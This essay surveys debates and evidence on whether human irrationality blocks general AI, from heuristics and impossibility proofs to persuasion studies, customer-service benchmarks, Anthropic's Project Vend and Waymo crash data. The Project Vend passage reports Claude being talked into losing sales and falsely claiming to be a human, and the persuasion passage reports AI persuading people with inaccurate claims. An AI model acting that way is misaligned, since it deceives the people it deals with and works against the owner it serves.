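Some researchers also defend apparent irrationality without appealing to emotion. Gigerenzer judges a way of deciding by how well it works in the world, not by its logical consistency. He calls a heuristic ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it, and he argues that many supposed biases are useful there. *CogBias* (2026) notes that both sides of this debate accept that heuristics lead to systematic departures from the standard rules in laboratory tests, but disagree about whether those departures are a fault.

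A simple rule can beat a complicated method even when thinking is free. The average squared error of an estimate has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is again the average error, and noise here means the irreducible error. Variance is how much the method's estimates would change if it learned from a different sample. Ignoring information usually adds bias but reduces variance.

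Suppose a café chain opens a branch that will sell an average of 50 cakes a day, with a daily standard deviation of 20. After four days, the manager could use the branch's own average as her forecast, which has no bias but a variance of 20²/4, or 100. She could instead ignore the branch's sales and use the chain's long-run average of 44. This has a squared bias of 36 and almost no variance, so it is the better forecast. The branch's own average becomes the better forecast after twelve days, when its variance falls to about 33.

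Gigerenzer calls this "less is more", and the effect can be large in practice. In 2009 the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared fourteen methods of choosing investments with dividing the money equally. None of the fourteen did consistently better on new data. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division.

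### What thinking costs

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths start from the fact that thinking uses up time and effort. Under their theory, resource rationality, the best way to decide is the one that gives the best result after subtracting the cost of deciding. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the quantity that they assign to any further piece of thinking:

value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation.

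A resource-rational person keeps thinking as long as this is positive.

Suppose Priya has to quote a price for a repair. Her last job cost $200, so she starts from there, although this one will really cost $264. Each minute of checking halves her remaining error and uses $5 worth of her time, and every dollar of error costs her a dollar. The first minute takes her to $232, the second to $248 and the third to $256. A fourth would improve the quote by $4 and cost $5, so she should stop. (She needn't know the true cost to do this, only how much another minute usually helps.)

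Her quote is $8 too low because she started low, and she would quote too low on every similar job. Psychologists call this tendency to stay near a starting figure anchoring, and it appears on most lists of human biases. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues argued in 2018 that it can result from using limited time sensibly.

### Whose shortcuts?

Every physical machine has limited time, memory and data, so both theories imply that a generally intelligent machine would need shortcuts, though not necessarily Priya's. If a machine could make the same checks for 30 cents each, it should make seven and stop 50 cents short of the true cost, an error in the same direction as hers but one-sixteenth the size. Likewise, a forecaster with twelve days of café sales should drop the rule that was best after four days.

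Gigerenzer starts from Simon's comparison of behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind as one blade and its environment as the other. A heuristic works because the two fit together, so the best heuristic may be different for a mind with a different memory or speed.

Narrow systems also need shortcuts. Chess programs rely on them, though these programs examine far more positions than a human player does. The need for shortcuts therefore can't explain why chess was easier than general intelligence.

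Some human traits may still be useful to almost any learner, as Mitchell suspected. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and the University of Edinburgh trained a program to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that rarely gives any reward. The program did much better when it received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. The researchers added this rudimentary form of curiosity as a number in the program's score. A machine that learns from people may also benefit from following their gaze or imitating them. These examples support Mitchell's claim about what the traits do, but the Atari program also shows that engineers can supply one of them without the rest of human psychology.

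### Do language models benefit from their biases?

Language models pick up human biases from text, so they offer a partial test of whether general intelligence needs human shortcuts. On tasks with a correct answer, the biases mostly seem to hurt. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces some failures to biases that models share with people and others to abilities that people have and models lack, such as switching easily between rules. Developers also removed some human-like errors in post-training while training models to reason better, which again suggests that the biases hurt.

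Counting a model's biases doesn't show how much they harm its performance. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using more than 2.8 million responses. A test like this shows how often a model departs from a standard, but those departures may not matter for a given task. In the Iowa gambling task, four of the five models that Li and colleagues tested reacted more strongly to losses than people did but still scored higher. Sensitivity to losses may even have helped, because the bad decks carry the largest penalties.

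Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second game, in which a coin was hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes and players bet on the box's colour. People bet more when the odds were better, which seems sensible. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of what they had whatever the odds, and earned the most. Gemini 1.5 Pro bet cautiously and earned less than the people did. Bold betting paid off in this game, but someone who bet real savings the same way could lose nearly everything on one bad draw.

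Whether a bias helps also depends on whose interests count. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that models' emotional valuations of money were skewed towards gains and changed with how researchers elicited them. An AI financial adviser could follow those valuations, maximise expected value or adopt its client's preferences. The study concludes that each option is misaligned in its own way, and that choosing between them is a question of values.

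Current models seem to economise on thought less well than the theories recommend. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning restored models' ability to count letters, but the computation required grew with the number of letters and had to be repeated for every count. With practice, a person learns to count with little effort. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave six leading models a fixed computation budget to divide among several problems. Five could solve more than half the problems, but only one scored above 50% on a measure of how sensibly it changed its strategy to suit the budget. Training may be part of the reason. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that if training favours long answers for their own sake, it can encourage a model to keep reasoning after its accuracy has stopped improving. *Counting on Thinking* suggests teaching models to perform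 frequent operations directly, so that most of the computation happens once, during training.

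## Is there a proof that machines cannot master human social behaviour?

More data or a different training objective might solve most of the problems described so far, but neither would help if the task were impossible for a machine. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that it is. They compare artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine and claim that nobody will ever engineer a machine with even the general cognitive performance of a crow.

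Landgrebe and Smith claim that general intelligence in machines is mathematically impossible, not just technically impossible, which means beyond today's technology. Their example of technical impossibility is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it uses. A few months after their book appeared, an American laboratory got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, though running the lasers had taken far more. Mathematical impossibility, however, is permanent. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop, and no future computer will change that.

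### The argument from complex systems

Slightly simplified, their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Artificial general intelligence requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
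5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with logic systems, whose behaviour a mathematical model can predict. A nuclear reactor is a logic system in normal operation but becomes a complex one if it gets out of control. Landgrebe and Smith list seven features, any one of which makes a system complex. The system may evolve. Its parts may affect one another in ways that depend on which parts they are, and several physical forces may act on them together. A flow of energy may drive the system, and its behaviour may depend on its context. It may be non-ergodic, which means that averaging over its past loses information needed to predict its future. It may also be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow into large ones.

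In a chaotic system, better measurement may not help prediction much. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity itself after 30 steps. Measuring a billion times more precisely extends the forecast by only another 30 steps.

Landgrebe and Smith find all seven features in human intelligence, and they describe languages and societies as complex systems made of complex systems. One of their examples is the right length for a pause in conversation, which differs between a memorial dinner and a cocktail party and may depend on the other person's rank or on whether he has just looked at his phone. They also cite *One Boy's Day*, a 1951 book in which psychologists recorded, in some 450 pages, everything a seven-year-old in a small Kansas town did on one day. Each action was tied to a particular setting, and a machine that emulated the boy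 would have to deal with all those settings as they changed.

Conversation also offers an enormous number of possibilities. If a speaker can choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, four turns allow a trillion conversations. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody could collect enough conversations to train a machine properly. But the large number doesn't establish this by itself. Simon's sixteen chess moves allow about 10²⁴ variations, and chess programs play well in positions that nobody has recorded.

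Landgrebe and Smith think the more important difference is that the rules of chess stay the same. A program can learn from games it plays against itself because the next game will follow the same rules. They argue that no sample of past conversations could represent future ones, since speakers keep changing what they mean and what they are trying to do. This is an extreme version of Gigerenzer's stable-world principle. Yet much of language, including most of its grammar and vocabulary, is stable from year to year, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models capture its regular patterns. How much a machine can do with those patterns has to be tested by building one.

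Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument in the second edition. The main additions, listed on the book's website, are a chapter on the limits of physics, a discussion of practical know-how, and an application of the argument to large language models. They regard ChatGPT as narrow AI because its training material, however vast, is finite, and because general intelligence requires coping with new situations. That requirement is reasonable, but a program that can discuss tax law and write a sonnet is much broader than a chess program. Calling both narrow hides the difference that the popular argument was meant to explain.

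### Does the model have to be perfect?

Rapaport replied that Landgrebe and Smith demand far more of machines than anyone demands of people. They say inexact predictions are not enough for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks, and they ask that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which human drivers are not. Rapaport would instead compare how many serious accidents machines and human drivers have, and he points out that a machine could pass that test even if it sometimes crashed in ways no human would. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that a machine will misread a cry for help or fail to understand a pun, as people sometimes do.

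Rapaport also doubts that a machine has to emulate a person. An emulation reproduces how a system works as well as what it does, whereas a simulation need only give the same outputs for the same inputs. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. There is also no generic human brain to emulate, because people vary. A machine would reach human level if its abilities fell anywhere within the human range.

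He also objects to the fourth premise. Turing proved that a program that solves the halting problem would lead to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. They argue that each existing mathematical method fails on complex systems, which shows at most that nobody knows how to model such systems now. To rule out a breakthrough, they rely partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it.

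Landgrebe and Smith have answered that perfection plays no role in their argument. They say mathematics can't model any complex system well enough, even a foraging parrot that solves a new problem without trial and error. Rapaport had noted that a textbook they rely on calls complex systems "algorithmic" and denies that they are incomprehensible. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the textbook is referring to natural processes, which follow laws that nobody can work out and write down in full.

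This answer removes one objection but makes the second and third premises harder to defend. If an imperfect model might be good enough, defenders of the argument have to show that no achievable model is. A general theorem about complex systems can't show that without a definition of "good enough". Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of artificial general intelligence also includes a machine that copes with the world about as well as people do, whether or not it works like a brain.

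Predicting a system also differs from producing behaviour that acceptably resembles it. A weather simulation can produce a realistic Paris summer, even though it can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next summer because the atmosphere is chaotic. Similarly, a machine that writes to a grieving colleague needs to produce a suitable letter, which need not be the exact one a particular person would have written.

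Engineers sometimes manage without a predictive model. Landgrebe and Smith observe that no mathematical model describes how friction slows a car's tyres, and they accept that engineers can test a machine by other means. Developers of language models likewise can't derive from equations what a model will write, so they train it, test it and change it. Testing can't guarantee good behaviour in every situation, which matters a great deal if a failure would be disastrous, but experience of a human employee can't guarantee it either.

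This argument does not depend on human irrationality. One of Landgrebe and Smith's standard examples of a complex system is turbulent water, which has no emotions. The argument would also apply to the crow, and it would apply unchanged to people who maximised expected value with perfect consistency, because blood would still flow through their brains and energy would still drive the activity there.

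### Computers that are not in the world

An older argument relies on knowledge that people can't put into words. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computers could not acquire human-like intelligence because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. A cyclist knows how to balance but can't write down the rules she follows, and Dreyfus thought that much of social life depends on such knowledge. The AI programs of his day couldn't acquire it because they worked with explicit rules written by programmers.

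Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, suggested that Dreyfus had shown only the limits of rule-based systems that don't learn. A neural network can learn from examples without anyone stating the rule, as people do when they learn to recognise a face. In his 2020 paper *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized*, the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland replied that learning doesn't solve the deeper problem, which is that computers are not in the world.

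Fjelland borrowed a story from the historian Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist sees patients who have nightmares, want to kill themselves, or are sure that people are watching them and mean them harm. He does his best, but they all get worse. Then we learn that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and his patients are prisoners there. To understand their behaviour, one has to know the world it belongs to.

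The prisoners are reacting sensibly to where they are. The observer mistakenly calls them irrational because he doesn't know their location. Anyone who hears only the first half of the story makes the same mistake, despite having a body and a childhood. A machine that learned the location would have the same clue as the reader. Fjelland would say that the machine couldn't grasp what the clue means. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that it couldn't respond appropriately.

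Some of the paper's other examples are less convincing now. Fjelland pointed to IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but disappointed doctors when IBM sold it for cancer care. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested a system built on an OpenAI language model on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. It diagnosed about 80% correctly, compared with 20% for experienced physicians. The physicians had to work without books or colleagues, and diagnosing a written case is only part of a doctor's job, but general-purpose models have clearly gone further in medicine than Watson did.

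Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Fjelland also argued that machines which only find correlations can't handle causes, because people learn about causes by acting on the world. By 2023, GPT-4, which had learned from text, could say which of two things causes the other in 97% of a standard set of pairs in tests by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues. It also correctly answered 92% of a set of questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The researchers found signs that GPT-4 had memorised part of the first set. Even so, text contains much of what people have learned by acting, and a machine can learn some of it from there.

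*Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024) endorses Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion and extends Fjelland's earlier argument to chatbots. Fjelland argues that because a computer is not in the world, it can't in principle distinguish an object from a representation of it, or reality from appearance, so chatbots will always be unreliable. Language models do state falsehoods with confidence, but people, who are in the world, also believe false things. Reliability comes in degrees, so even if chatbots are always unreliable to some degree, that doesn't settle whether a machine could become as reliable as a person. A robot with cameras, or a program that can run an experiment and read the result, has some contact with the world, and it is unclear how much more Fjelland's argument would require.

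This argument comes closer than the others for impossibility to explaining why people might learn about each other more easily than machines learn about people. Someone who has been embarrassed needs fewer examples to recognise embarrassment. But the advantage comes from similar bodies and a shared culture, and it would exist among perfectly rational people too. A rational visitor who knew nothing of local customs would misjudge the pause at the memorial dinner just as badly.

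### A theorem about learning from people

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, offered what Rapaport had found missing in Landgrebe and Smith, an actual theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claimed to prove that building human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial in its size, such as n² or n³. Take a computer that performs a billion steps a second and a problem of size 100. A method that needs n³ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second. One that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years.

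Their proof concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning, restated by Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. An engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with what a person did in it. She must find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

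B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that would pass as human in situation s, and n is the length of the description of s. If 20 out of 100 possible replies would pass, a program that picks replies at random succeeds 20% of the time, and the engineer's program has to do only slightly better. The required margin, ε(n), can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n. Her method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n.

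Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set a low bar. They reason that if meeting even this bar is intractable, a convincing imitation of a person must be at least as hard. They also give their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, ideal working conditions, so that real engineers should do no better.

The proof connects her task to another, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already know to be intractable (on the usual assumptions about hard problems). In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits, x, with a single bit, y. He is promised that one of two things is true, and he has to say which. Either some short, fast program computes y from x without error, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

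Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone trying to find out whether a set of examples follows a perfect rule could give her method those examples, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than chance, a perfect rule would have to exist. If repeated attempts never produced such a program, there would almost certainly be no such rule. Her method would therefore solve a problem that no fast method can solve, so it cannot exist.

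In an abstract for the MathPsych conference, van Rooij concluded that AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". She and her colleagues don't deny that thinking is a form of computation, but they hold that nobody could find the right program from examples in a realistic amount of time.

In the first of the two cases, a short program predicts the behaviour perfectly, so the noise ceiling is 100%. The problem is hard because that program is hard to find, not because the behaviour is noisy. Someone's answers could follow a secret code with complete consistency and still be impossible, in practice, to learn from examples. The behaviour of the woman who picks option A at random 70% of the time is easy to learn, because a single number describes it. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that irrationality or emotion is the obstacle.

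### Which data?

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that D changes meaning during the argument. It is first the distribution of situations and human responses, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The method for AI-by-Learning might work on human behaviour but fail on the strange data in Perfect-vs-Chance. It then wouldn't solve that problem, and there would be no contradiction.

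According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues proved that no method can learn every rule that a computer could follow quickly, which computer scientists had broadly known since the 1980s. But human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Nearly all of a person's chess moves, for example, are legal.

He shows the gap by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The proof needs no other change, because no step in it uses a fact about people. It would then imply that learning to label the photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do this well in 2012. A similar substitution would make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey, which is trivial.

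A family of problems can be hard even if many of its members are easy. In one well-known family, each problem is to decide whether all the conditions on a list can be true together. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list, but there is one for lists in which each condition involves at most two variables. A proof that learning from people is intractable would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. That would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which doesn't exist.

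Guerzhoy considers a way to repair the proof. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so the data on human behaviour might include some that no machine could learn from. The repair would also require that this behaviour be worth learning. A spy, for example, could encrypt messages with a random key that she uses once and then burns. No machine could predict her output from her messages, but neither could a human colleague, and nobody would call this a limit on social intelligence. The task would be much easier if the data included her working.

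Real learners also start with built-in leanings, which researchers call inductive biases. An image network of the kind that succeeded in 2012, for example, looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for many other kinds of data. A report on one of van Rooij's talks by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, gives the theorem with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is such an assumption.

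Children show that the condition matters, because they learn to behave like the people around them from less than twenty years of examples. Learning human behaviour from human data therefore can't be hopeless for every learner. Evolution presumably gave children a helpful bias, which it had hundreds of millions of years to find. Engineers might never find an equivalent, but they can copy, run tests and borrow from a vast written record of human behaviour, and no theorem shows that their search must take as long as evolution's did.

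Models trained on psychology experiments already predict people's choices much better than chance, which shows that the human data in those experiments aren't among the hard cases. This doesn't refute the theorem, because it allows some distributions to be easy and gives no running time for a problem of any particular size. Van Rooij and colleagues could rightly reply that choosing between gambles is only a small part of human behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved machines can't learn all of it.

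### Perfectly rational and still unpredictable

There is an impossibility theorem about predicting other people, but it assumes that they are rational. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the unpredictability of rational agents among its results. The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young proved a version in 2001, using games like matching pennies in which the stakes vary slightly and each player knows only her own.

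Suppose Anna and her opponent play such a game repeatedly, and each tries to predict the other from past rounds. A rational player chooses between heads and tails at random only if her forecast makes the two exactly equally good. Otherwise one face is better, and she is certain to show it. But an opponent who predicted that would exploit it, and if Anna predicted his response, she would change her choice. They could both settle into accurate forecasts only if each randomised in exactly the proportions that leave the other indifferent. Since neither knows the other's stakes, they have no way to find those proportions. Foster and Young proved that in such games at least one player will keep making wrong forecasts, whatever learning methods the two use.

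The theorem applies to people and machines, and it depends on the players being rational. If Anna habitually switched faces on 60% of her turns, as people tend to, her opponent could learn to predict her.

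## Are tasks that involve people the ones on which AI lags?

If human irrationality were the main obstacle to general intelligence, AI should trail humans most at persuading, consoling and serving people and driving among them, and least at tasks that involve nobody else. Forecasting contests and games such as Diplomacy don't show that pattern, and neither do most of the newest results on other tasks. But nearly all of those results come from short encounters between strangers, which may make AI look more capable than it is.

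### Changing people's minds

Persuaders can only guess at another person's reasons and feelings, so the popular argument implies that persuasion should be one of the last skills a machine learns. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested persuasion in 18,978 online conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

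| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried hard to help the humans. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the topics, received pay for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates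 was higher than the AI's average.

The AI seems to have won because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

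So a strategy that works on most people was enough, and the AI didn't need unusual insight into the other person. Many of the human persuaders tried a more personal approach, using stories, shared values or careful listening, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. But an AI that wrote no more than a human still tied with some of the best debaters in the world, so speed wasn't making up for a weakness in dealing with people.

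The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had collected money for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the fundraisers by about 7p. Because the stake was only £1, the result may not carry over to regular giving or voting.

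Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had much lasting effect. When the researchers asked participants about the policies again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Textbook answers about feelings

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. One question asks whether Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor is leaving, is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Another asks what to do when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting.

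The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies, who were mostly students. The models led by 18 points on the two tests of identifying what someone feels, and by 26 to 30 points on the three on handling a feeling. When Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests (two in shortened form) to 467 other people, they averaged 62%, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

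One objection is that such tests reward textbook answers, because experts or psychological theories set the answer keys. In the test with the crying colleague, a theory of conflict management determines when to compromise, when to give way and when to stand firm, and each of its five strategies is correct in four of the twenty questions. A model trained on the theory has an advantage over a student who hasn't read it, and may never have to show that the advice works on a real colleague.

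Models may also have been trained on the questions, since some of the tests are on the internet, but this is unlikely to fully explain their lead. The questions in one workplace test are under copyright, and the models' lead there was as large as on any other test (86% against 56%). ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests that people found about as difficult as the originals, and raters judged 88% of its scenarios not to be close copies. But ChatGPT-4 supplied the answers to its own questions, so this shows that it can write such tests well, not that it has good judgment.

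*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar result about six months earlier. It compared five chatbots with 276 people on what to do in awkward social situations, and three of the chatbots did better than the people. Again, experts had decided which answers were good.

This objection doesn't apply to live conversations, which have no answer key. Participants in the charity experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the fundraisers. People who have just been persuaded may rate their partner highly on everything, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out about similar ratings. Still, if the models knew the theory but couldn't apply it, people would probably notice within ten minutes.

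Schlegel and colleagues add that people don't always act on what they know about emotions, because they may be tired, in a bad mood or busy. A test measures people at their best, so it may understate a model's advantage over a tired person. It may also overstate the advantage, because real situations are ambiguous and spread over many conversations, while the test questions contain everything needed to answer them.

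### Customers played by software

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark from the customer-service software company Sierra, tests whether a model can handle a customer's request from start to finish. A second language model plays the customer, who might want to exchange a pair of shoes. The model under test has to find out what the customer wants, look up the order, follow the shop's rules on exchanges and make the change. It passes only if the shop's database ends up in exactly the right state and the customer has received all the necessary information.

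In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of these tasks. Sierra reported that by March 2026 leading models routinely passed more than 80% of the airline and retail tasks. They did equally well on a later set about mobile phones, where the model must also guide customers through steps that only the customers can take. These results show fast progress, but without a score for trained human staff on the same tasks, we can't tell whether models lag behind people.

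Sierra then added a set of banking tasks that require the model to find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents. The best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% at the first attempt. Giving it the right documents raised its pass rate to only about 40%, so search wasn't the only problem. One task requires several steps in the right order, including refusing a customer's later claim that contradicts the bank's policy. A model that skips a step fails the whole task. Sierra later put the remaining headroom at about 63 points, so the best model was passing around 37%.

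The banking customers are simulated, like the airline customers, so human psychology can't explain why scores fell from over 80% to 25.5%. The models had more rules to find and more steps to get right. *τ-Voice* makes a similar comparison between text and speech. It tested spoken versions of 278 tasks, on which GPT-5 scored 85% in text. Voice agents scored 31% to 51%, even with clean audio. By April 2026 the best voice system had reached 67%, up from 30% in August 2025, and Sierra credits much of the gain to a speech model that reasons before it answers.

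These benchmarks are a seriously weak test of the popular argument because language models, not people, play the customers. As Liu and colleagues found with gambles, language models tend to assume that people are more rational than they are, so a simulated customer may be more orderly than a real one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for humans. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers with real people, kept the model and the scoring the same, and measured how differently the two kinds of customer behaved.

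The scores are also less exact than they look. Sierra has corrected some faulty tasks, but *J-tau* (2026) reports that others are still impossible to solve or have no single right answer. It also reports that the benchmark's method of combining scores overestimates some models.

### A shop with real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop with real customers in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The model chose the stock, looked for suppliers online, set prices and answered customers over the office messaging system.

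The shop lost money. Staff talked the model into repeated discounts and goaded it into selling tungsten cubes for much less than they had cost. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all its customers. It also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending business in *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a slightly older model, started with $500 and finished with an average of about $2,200, while the one human who tried it finished with $844. Some runs went badly wrong, and Backlund and Petersson ran each model only a few times. Even so, this is the closest thing to a matched comparison in which the model did better, and it supports the popular argument. The simulated customers bought according to a formula, and the model did much worse with real customers,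 who negotiated.

But the real customers were behaving rationally. It makes sense to ask for a discount from a shopkeeper that always agrees, and it would have been easy to predict that they would ask again. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. Claude also made some mistakes when customers weren't pressuring it. When one offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

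Anthropic ran a second phase with newer models and other changes, including an AI manager called Seymour Cash, whose job was to set goals and approve decisions. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80%, that the shop gave away half as many items, and that it began to make money. But when the Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom late in 2025, reporters persuaded the AI to give away its stock, including a games console.

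In the persuasion experiments, AI was better than experts at persuading people, but in the shop it was worse than most shopkeepers at resisting persuasion. Instructions and training may explain the difference. The experiments gave the model one clear aim that suited its training as an informative assistant. In the shop, the customer's wishes conflicted with the owner's profit.

### Pedestrians and other drivers

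Driving was a favourite example of the popular argument long before language models. In the 2017 essay *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, noted that pedestrians and drivers in a crowded city settle who goes first with a glance or a small movement. He doubted that self-driving cars could do the same, and warned that cautious cars could hold up traffic and that people would take advantage of them.

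Google began its self-driving project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now operates in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the cars had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at intersections.

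Waymo has since published figures for more miles, again with 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. That is 62 fewer than it would expect from human drivers, or about 5 crashes instead of about 67. By March 2026, Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver, and EVwire reports the company's claim of 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

An independent study found a smaller but still large safety advantage for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), excluded incidents too minor for most people to report to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 remaining crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

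Two of the institute's figures fit Brooks's warning better. Waymo had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes, a larger reduction than for crashes overall, so its advantage must be smaller in collisions between vehicles. And its crash rate was only 35% below the human rate in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix, perhaps because San Francisco's streets are more crowded. But other people cause some of these crashes, for example by running into a Waymo at a red light, and the car can't always prevent that by predicting traffic better.

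Human drivers are also an easy standard in one respect, because they include people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. A self-driving car can crash less often than the average driver without understanding pedestrians better than a sober driver does. It can watch in every direction and leave enough room to stop when someone does something odd. Like the cooks in Strouse and colleagues' kitchen, it copes with unpredictable behaviour rather than predicting it.

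Brooks also warned that cautious cars would get in the way, which crash rates don't measure. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the traffic lights went out and drivers had to take turns. Many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, and that too many requests had come in at once. Human drivers handled the junctions better that evening, though the backlog of requests caused part of Waymo's failure.

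### Hard tasks with nobody in them

Some tasks that don't involve people have been at least as hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, a player enters a small game world without instructions and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of these worlds. According to the foundation, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. In the same months, Hackenburg and colleagues were finding that AI could out-argue expert debaters.

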